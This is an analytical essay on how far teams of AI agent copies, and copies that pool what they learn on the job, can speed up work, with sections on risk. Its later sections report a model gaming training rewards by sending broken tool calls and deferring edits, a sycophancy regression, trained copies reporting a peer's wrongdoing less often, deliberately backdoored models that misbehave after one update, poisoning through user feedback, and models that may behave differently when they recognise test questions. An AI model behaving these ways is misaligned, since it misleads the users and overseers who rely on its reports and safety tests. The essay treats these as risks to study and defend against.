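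The time horizon measures one agent, and it deliberately leaves out the work that is easiest to share among copies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and that the same applies to searching a huge amount of text. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. So when a model's time horizon doubles, each member of a team improves, which adding copies could not achieve.

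The professionals METR hires for comparison have about five years' experience on average, but like the agent, they are new to the task. METR likens their speed to that of a new employee or a freelancer and says that someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. The test therefore does not capture much of the disadvantage of lacking continual learning, which Dwarkesh Patel complains about. An agent could have a 27-hour horizon and still fall well behind an employee in their second year at the same firm.

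Models do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

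In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working unaided, had completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. These figures count single tasks handed over by researchers, so they don't measure what a large team of agents could do together.

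In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such figures that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work. At a success rate of 80%, the horizons he estimates from benchmarks for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He puts the benchmark horizon of the strongest models in September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

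In OpenAI's two figures, success falls from 80% on 12-minute tasks to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, a slow decline for tasks at least ten times as long. If length were the main difficulty, one would expect a steeper fall. Many failures must have other causes, such as an unclear request or a fact about the company's systems that the agent didn't have. Learning on the job could supply the missing facts, but it could not fix impossible tasks, which Naam includes among the objections to his argument.

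METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole laboratory. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

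Frozen copies alone did not produce this doubling. The laboratory also had its human researchers and its chips, and it replaced its models several times during the period. Still, the estimate is evidence that frozen copies can contribute substantially to AI research.

### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of team structure, model and task, with the same tools and a similar allowance of tokens for each arrangement. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team under a lead agent scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could already do about 45% of the work, because there was less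 to gain and coordination still used tokens.

The models in that study were not trained to work in teams. Zarov and colleagues tested whether training would help. They took an open model with 120 billion weights and ran 200 rounds of reinforcement learning in which teams of up to nine copies attempted a task together. Every copy received the same reward, based on the team's total result, and the researchers did not try to measure individual contributions. Each attempt had a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five. Copies that divided the work well got more done before time ran out, so the training favoured useful delegation.

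The table shows how the trained model, Avalon-M1-Mini, performed in different arrangements. The "longer single run" is one agent that must produce as many tokens as the eight-hire team before answering. In the "eight separate attempts", eight copies work without communicating and a ninth picks one of their answers.

| Kind of task | One agent | Team, up to 2 hires | Team, up to 4 hires | Team, up to 8 hires | Longer single run | Eight separate attempts |
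|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional jobs (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Changing existing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
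| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

The eight-hire team did much better than one agent at proofs and professional jobs, but worse at both kinds of programming. Adding hires helped steadily only on professional jobs and reports, where the work is easy to divide. Separate attempts did best at finding obscure facts, because only one search has to succeed and the right answer is easy to recognise.

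Most of the team's advantage came from doing more thinking. On the benchmarks where the eight-hire team beat one agent, the longer single run recovered about four-fifths of the gain. The team mainly saved time, taking about a third as long as the longer single run and a little over half as long as the eight separate attempts, counting only the time needed to generate text and run tools.

Results were much the same on long projects. On open-ended research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, the teams with two and four hires fell behind the single agent at first while they planned and hired, then overtook it after about 24 minutes. They finished at 19.2% and 19.8%, compared with 18.5% for the single agent and 18.1% for the team with eight hires. These differences are small, and the model tested is well below the frontier.

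Zarov and colleagues put two other open models into the harness Avalon-M1-Mini was trained in, and each did worse as an eight-hire team than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Avalon-M1-Mini did better as a team on 12 of 16, by 3.6 points on average across all 16. Unfamiliarity with the harness may explain some of the other models' worse results. During training, lead engineers rose from about 1% of Avalon's hires in software projects to 11%, and the share of all runs in which one copy reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The lead engineer wrote the first working version for the others to extend instead of spending its time managing, and they read its record 15 times as often as they read one another's.

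Just over three hours into one team's work on a chess program, the lead engineer reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests passed and listed which colleague was working on each group of failures. A human team would use much the same kind of report. So some of what teams of copies lacked was skill at teamwork, which a developer can train in advance for every later project, without any learning on the job.

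In two of three test scenarios, the training had the worrying side effect of making copies less likely to report a colleague's wrongdoing to people. The copies still almost always refused harmful actions. The researchers suspect the drop in reporting occurred because the training did not reward telling outsiders.

### The part that can't be shared

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that cannot be split limits how much faster extra processors can finish it. The same reasoning applies to copies. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N copies divide the rest perfectly, the speed-up is

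speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 hours, and 10 of those hours can't be split among copies, so s = 0.1. With 1,000 copies, the other 90 hours shrink to 0.09 hours, and the project takes 10.09 hours. The speed-up is 100 / 10.09, or about 9.9. A million copies would raise it only to about 10.

| Share that can't be split | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
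|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The Avalon results give a rough idea of s in practice. A team of nine worked about three times as fast as one agent that produced as many tokens. Putting N = 9 and a speed-up of 3 into the formula gives s = 25%, which would limit an unlimited number of copies to a four-fold speed-up. The true limit for this system may be lower, because the formula ignores the time copies spend on messages and plans, and that time grows with the team.

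Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. If 1,000 copies spend 10% of their time on work that can't be split and the rest on separate parts of a larger job, they do 0.1 + 0.9 × 1,000 ≈ 900 times as much as one copy would in the same time. Anthropic's DNA search could grow this way because more copies could search more DNA, but a company needs only one set of annual accounts.

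Research lies somewhere in between. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has written about how such limits apply to Anthropic's staff, though he gives this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and output depends on both growing together, then instant coding would at most double output, because they could spend all their time on the other work. One commenter wrote that AI now lets them test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

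METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check how strong that finding is.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies with the same weights tend to fail at the same tasks. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin flip, at least one of the six would have succeeded on 98% of the tasks. In fact, at least one succeeded on only about two-thirds, so even someone who could always pick out the right answer could not have solved more than that with these six attempts.

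The effect on averaging or voting is easy to calculate. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of N copies' estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many fully independent estimates:

N_effective = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

The effective number of independent copies follows Amdahl's formula, with the correlation ρ in place of the serial fraction s. A thousand copies are equivalent to about 9.9 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and to about two if it is 0.5.

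Copies can also waste effort by duplicating one another's work. When Carlini's 16 agents tried to compile the whole of Linux, they all ran into the same fault, each fixed it, and then overwrote one another's changes. He solved this by using GCC, an established compiler written by people, to compile most of the files, chosen at random. The agents' compiler handled the rest, so each agent ran into different faults.

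The reviews that Avalon's teams learned to carry out help with some errors. A reviewer has a fresh context window, so it can spot a slip made in a long session, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that both it and the writer learned in training. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams of agents working separately amplified errors 17-fold compared with one agent, while teams with a lead agent that combined their work amplified them about four-fold. Tests and established programs like GCC are better checks because they don't depend on what the model learned. A second model from another developer may also help, though it has probably learned from much of the same text.

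With continual learning, copies in different workplaces would come to make different mistakes, which would make voting among them more useful. But if the developer then merged what they had learned into one set of weights and gave it to every copy, the copies would again be identical and tend to make the same mistakes.

### Limits that learning would lift

Suppose the 10 hours of the 100-hour project that can't be split consist of two hours of someone explaining the firm's rules to the lead agent, three of the lead making decisions, and five of everybody waiting for a partner's approval. A lead that remembered the rules from the last project would cut the total from 10.09 hours to 8.09. It might also make decisions faster and avoid some rework, but the partner's approval would still take five hours.

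METR points out that most real work also draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with existing code. Continual learning or good notes would help most with such work. The lack of this knowledge probably explains some of the difference between benchmark results and OpenAI's internal results, though the published figures don't show how much.

Equipment and experiments can also limit what teams of copies achieve. Human scientists did all the laboratory work in Anthropic's biology group, according to Bot Mutiny, so better memory would not have made the cells grow faster. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed proteins that bind to chosen targets. Some runs lasted 48 hours and could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously. The sessions could work on separate targets in parallel,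 but each needed its own share of the chips.

Judgment is harder to classify. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running partly on the job. METR's staff rejected every evaluation that the models designed, and a model that could update its weights might improve if it were told why. But models learn less than people do from each example, so the staff would have to review a great many designs.

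## How much shared learning would add, and to whom

The teams in the last section had only what their model knew at release and what they wrote down as they worked. If copies could instead learn lasting skills on the job, and a developer could pool those skills without loss, how much more the copies could do would depend largely on how rare the useful lessons are.

### How soon a pool meets a lesson

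A simple model helps here. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real job. Suppose a copy has probability p of meeting a certain lesson on any given day, and learns it the first time. If n copies share everything they learn, the probability that all of them have the lesson after t days is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

The term (1 − p)^(nt) is the chance that the lesson never came up in nt days of work. The table shows P after 30 days.

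| How often one copy meets the lesson | 1 copy | 1,000 pooled copies | 1,000,000 pooled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 3% | 100% |

If a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of encountering a lesson on any given day, it has a 3% chance of learning it within a month on its own. A pool of 1,000 copies that share what they learn has a 63% chance of learning it on the first day. Pooling adds little for the most common lessons, because each copy soon learns them anyway. Once a pool has learned almost every lesson of a given rarity, adding copies helps only with rarer ones.

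The gain from pooling depends heavily on the assumption that one encounter is enough. If a copy needs 50 examples of something that happens one day in 10, it will take about 500 days to learn it alone, while 1,000 pooled copies will see about 100 examples on the first day. The less a model learns from each example, the more it gains from pooling, even for common lessons.

The model also treats every lesson as new and useful to everyone, though many lessons, as in the accounting example, are already known from training or apply to only one firm.

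### How many rare lessons a job contains

In December 2025 Patel expected the first 1,000 consulting agents to each learn a lot from their work and the next 1,000 to learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that all the others had missed. A reader replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site thought this might be true of consulting, but argued that many jobs involve a large number of problems that are individually rare. The reader expected even the billionth copy doing AI research or physical work to come across something important and new.

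The benefit of shared learning depends heavily on how much of the work calls for rare lessons. Suppose a job has 10 lessons that each come up one day in 10, and 1,000 lessons that each come up one day in 1,000, so that each group accounts for about one problem a day. After 30 days, a lone copy would already have the lesson it needs 49% of the time. A pool of 1,000 copies that shared their lessons would have it practically always, and a million copies would do no better.

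If there are also a million rarer lessons, each needed one day in a million, together they also supply about one problem a day. The lone copy then has the right lesson 33% of the time, the pool of 1,000 has it 68% of the time, and the pool of a million has it practically always. Neither Patel nor the reader counts the rare problems in any real job, so it is hard to say which case is closer to the truth.

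Even if each additional lesson improves a copy's accuracy less than the last, the gains in finished work may not shrink. Automating all of a researcher's job would be worth far more than automating 90–99% of it. If a project requires 20 correct judgments in a row, a copy that gets each one right 95% of the time finishes the project 36% of the time, and one that gets each right 99.9% of the time finishes it 98% of the time.

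Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that contact with the real world is the main source of ability. Models get good at what they can practise. For most work, developers have plenty of descriptions and advice but no record of people actually doing it. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. More efficient learning can't help if the data don't exist, and simulation can't supply them because nobody knows how customers or opponents will react until someone acts. Reed compares this to spending weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game, and having his plans fail almost at once. He expects a data centre of automated researchers, cut off from the economy, to get better at its own tests without becoming generally superintelligent.

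If Reed is right, the success of frozen copies in mathematics and programming is weak evidence of how well they would do most other work, and they would improve at that work mainly by pooling what they learn in use. Beren Millidge, who suggested the "hive mind" model, is less worried. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls a lasting gap between training environments and the real world unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. But when asked what could prevent superintelligence by 2036, he named that gap, together with a failure to solve continual learning. Reed relies mostly on analogies, which fit negotiation or management better than bookkeeping, because bookkeeping has many written rules and worked examples.

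Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has measured what its shared model, Composer, gains from real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it to everyone. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported a larger gain for an earlier model that suggests the next edit. Users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate, but it made 21% fewer of them, so part of the gain may have come from making no suggestion when its confidence was low.

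Composer's gains are small for so much experience, which fits Patel's expectation. But Composer had already practised in simulated programming environments, which are unusually realistic. Jackson and colleagues say the person giving the instructions is the hardest thing to simulate. A field without good simulators might gain much more from real use.

### When copies imitate one another

The coverage model assumes that every copy keeps exploring. But *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) found that language models often stop exploring once they can see what others have discovered.

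In the first test, ten agents chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs for 100 rounds. Each round, an agent could look at a peer's last choice and its payoff, but thinking about it used tokens from the same budget as making its own choice. A simple hand-written rule earned more when it could observe peers, while three language models earned 30–52% less per token than they did alone. In 93% of comparable cases, the option that a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better than any it had found itself. But the groups soon settled on a few options and stopped trying the rest, and some agents spent so long deciding whom to copy that they ran out of tokens before acting. Reserving tokens for acting, or forcing some independent search, did not give the groups an advantage over solo agents.

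In the second test, agents wrote and revised skill files. Seeing other agents' files helped one model find good skills sooner and cut another's learning cost by a third. But neither model's group did better than the same number of agents learning alone with as many tokens. By the end, most agents' skills descended from one or two of the group's first revisions.

This affects the formula because n should count independent searchers. A thousand copies that all refine the same two ideas explore much less than a thousand that each start somewhere different. However, each agent in these tests pursued only its own reward, whereas a developer could tell its copies to look in different places. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes a system in which a central program collects sessions from many users, revises the skill files and sends them to every agent. The users' different jobs would keep the experience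 varied.

### Would one developer pull ahead?

Patel has given two different answers. In December 2025 he expected no runaway winner, because after some developer made early progress on continual learning, rivals would work out the method by using the product and soon improve on it. Earlier advantages that were supposed to compound, such as data from chat users, had done little to reduce competition. In August 2026 he wrote that the returns to being ahead would accelerate, because the best model would attract the most difficult work and learn from it.

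These views conflict less than they seem to. Rivals can copy a method after seeing that it works, but not the experience another company's model has gathered with it. That company's advantage depends mainly on how long the experience stays valuable.

Economists have studied shared learning in ordinary products. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improve the product for all, from learning within one user's repeated use, which improves it for that user. They find that a firm's advantage depends partly on the shape of its learning curve. In speech recognition, the advantage largely disappeared because better AI and public datasets meant companies needed less of their own customer data, according to an article published by the consultancy Oxera (2021).

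The same can happen in the coverage model. Suppose a leader has 1,000 pooled copies, a rival has 100, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of coming across a particular lesson. After one day, the leader has a 63% chance of having the lesson and the rival 10%. After 10 days, the chances are about 100% and 63%, and after 30 days the rival's has reached 95%. But if each lesson goes out of date after 10 days and another replaces it, the leader has the current lesson about 90% of the time and the rival 37%, and the rival never catches up. A lead from learning in use should therefore last longest in fields that change quickly. It could also grow if the better model kept attracting more users.

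Learning within one customer's work would give an AI developer a different advantage, because the customer would find it harder to switch. A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. But if a model had spent months learning how a firm works, Patel argues, changing supplier would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. The AI developer could then charge more, even if its shared model were no better than its rivals'.

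Rivals have so far caught up within months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models that anyone can download with the best closed ones available to the public. On December 3 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were 71 to 130 days behind when they came out. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap is wider on some tests. Barry reports a lag of 6–7 months on cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* reports 8–10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4–6 months on public ones. Private tests are harder to train for, so they are probably the better guide. Raschka notes that developers may also have reached the same scores earlier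 with unreleased models.

These figures are evidence against a decisive lead, one that rivals could no longer close, but only for models whose advantage comes mainly from training before release. The reader on Patel's site suggests that such leads haven't compounded because better methods and data have mostly been available to everyone, and more computing power has helped all the companies. Experience from millions of private work sessions wouldn't spread this way. A rival could still learn something by questioning the leader's model and training on its answers, but it wouldn't know which questions would bring out the rare lessons.

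Nathan Lambert expects shared learning to matter. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he is surprised that closed models have not increased their lead over open ones, given how much more computing power their developers have. He thinks real use by people doing their jobs is the first clear technical area where closed developers can dominate, possibly through online reinforcement learning on user feedback.

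Cursor's experience is a partial counterexample. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own programming benchmark, compared with 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Cursor built it from a downloadable model by Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. So a smaller company with good access to users came close to the leaders in programming, though the scores don't show how much of this came from learning in use.

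Companies that hold valuable records may also keep the gains for themselves. Reed thinks they have much more bargaining power than they realise. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, a publisher of legal and business information, trains an open-weight model further on its own material. C3 AI uses a programming system that does not appear in public training data. Models that looked up the system's documentation had a pass rate of only 11% on the firm's internal coding test. Adding agents and tools raised this to about 60%, but answers took around two minutes. A developer can't pool lessons like these unless the firm agrees.

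A developer also has a reason not to deploy its best model everywhere. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote that before its general release GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage", and that it let his team move some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). A developer has to weigh that private lead against the lessons it misses by releasing late.

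A lag of a few months may also matter more as progress speeds up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long. Learning in use could produce a decisive lead if work has a long tail, lessons go out of date quickly and customers stay with the leader. Nobody has yet shown that all three conditions hold in any large field.

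### One bad lesson in every copy

The coverage formula also applies to harmful lessons. Suppose a copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of learning something harmful, such as a false belief or a planted instruction. If 1,000 copies learn separately for 30 days, about three of them will learn something harmful. If they pool everything without checking, there is a 95% chance that all 1,000 will have at least one harmful lesson. A filter that stopped 99% of harmful lessons would lower that chance to about 3%, so a large pool needs a very good filter.

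Mistakes have already spread this way without an attacker. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users. OpenAI thinks the cause may have been a combination of changes that had looked good separately, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

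Composer also learned ways to avoid penalties. When a task looked likely to fail, it would deliberately send a broken command to one of its tools, because the training system discarded such cases instead of penalising them. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both and changed the rewards. A pooled system that gets a new version every few hours can spread a correction as fast as a mistake, if someone notices the mistake.

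Anyone attacking a shared model would try to avoid notice. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user could lastingly change a shared model for everyone, using only prompts and votes on its answers. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden loyalties in AI systems, identifies continual learning as a way to poison a model without access to the developer's systems.

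Large pools of users offer some protection against manipulation. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves that, for one method of learning from users' preferences, the number of preferences an attacker has to control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, the attacker has to control 10 times as many preferences, so one person with a few accounts would have less influence. But the required share of preferences falls to a tenth of what it was, so a group that could always recruit 1% of users would find the larger pool easier to influence.

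### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test of a fixed model goes out of date once the model starts to learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives an example of how this could happen without any attack. A coding assistant refuses to help with a security exploit, and the user says they are a professional who needs it for a legitimate test. Many such users are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less often than it did in the safety test. It might also learn to recognise test questions by their style and treat them more carefully than ordinary requests.

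Even a very thorough test of a model's answers can't guarantee how it will behave after an update, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights. One version has weights 1 and 1, and another has 10 and 0.1. Both return the input unchanged, so their answers are always identical. Now one training step raises each weight by a tenth of the other. The first version's weights become 1.1 and 1.1, so it multiplies its input by 1.21. The second version's become 10.01 and 1.1, so it multiplies its input by about 11.

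Bakman and colleagues built the same weakness into language models. They trained each model to answer safely, but to answer badly after one further training step on harmless, unrelated data. The models passed the standard tests, then gave away private information, answered harmful requests or became dishonest after that step. Larger models could hide more bad behaviour. The researchers created these models on purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models are this fragile. It does mean that a developer who updates a model several times a day can't rely on tests run before the latest update.

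A developer can retest after each update, as Cursor does. *RADE* (2026) proposes using one permanent set of requests and one fresh set each time, together with a simple measure of drift between version t and the next:

D = probability that g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x), for a request x

Here g is the type of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If 2 out of 1,000 responses change type, D is 0.2%, and someone can look at those two. D does not count changes in an answer's content if its type stays the same.

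Small changes can also add up. A model updated every five hours changes 144 times in 30 days. If D were 0.2% each time, up to 29% of responses could differ in type by the end, though some changes might reverse earlier ones. A developer should therefore also compare each version with the one that testers originally approved. The Oxford group suggests a limit on drift, with automatic retesting when a model exceeds it, which would do this. It also suggests logging what the model learns and keeping the parts that learn separate from the parts that hold its safety behaviour. It says none of these ideas is fully developed.

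Patel would replace the single check before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. That would suit a changing model better, but a bad lesson could spread for weeks before an inspector saw it. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that frozen systems are not a safer alternative, because they get worse or need people to step in as the world changes. It adds that a learning system could adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch. This is a fair point about systems that run for years without updates, but it is weaker for language models, which developers replace every few months.

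### Leaving the copies different

A developer could also let copies share only part of what they learn. Patel expects learning during use to make AI systems more diverse. He counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, all quite similar because they trained on roughly the same data. Copies with different experience would make fewer of the same mistakes and might explore more than the groups that Jha and colleagues studied. A harmful lesson that wasn't shared would affect only the copy that learned it.

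Pooling lessons within groups of copies would be a compromise. The table continues the illustration, with 1,000 copies that work for 30 days and no filter on the lessons. The useful lesson turns up one day in 1,000 and the harmful one, one day in 10,000.

| Arrangement | Chance that a copy has the useful lesson | Chance that it has the harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate copies | 3% | 0.3% |
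| Ten groups of 100 | 95% | 26% |
| One pool of 1,000 | 100% | 95% |

Ten groups give up little of the benefit here and avoid most of the harm. The groups could check one another, since a lesson that several of them learned independently is less likely to be wrong or planted. But each group would take ten times as long to find a lesson that turns up one day in a million, so they would lose most in jobs where many of the lessons are rare. They would also cost more to run if each had its own weights, and each would need its own safety tests after every update.
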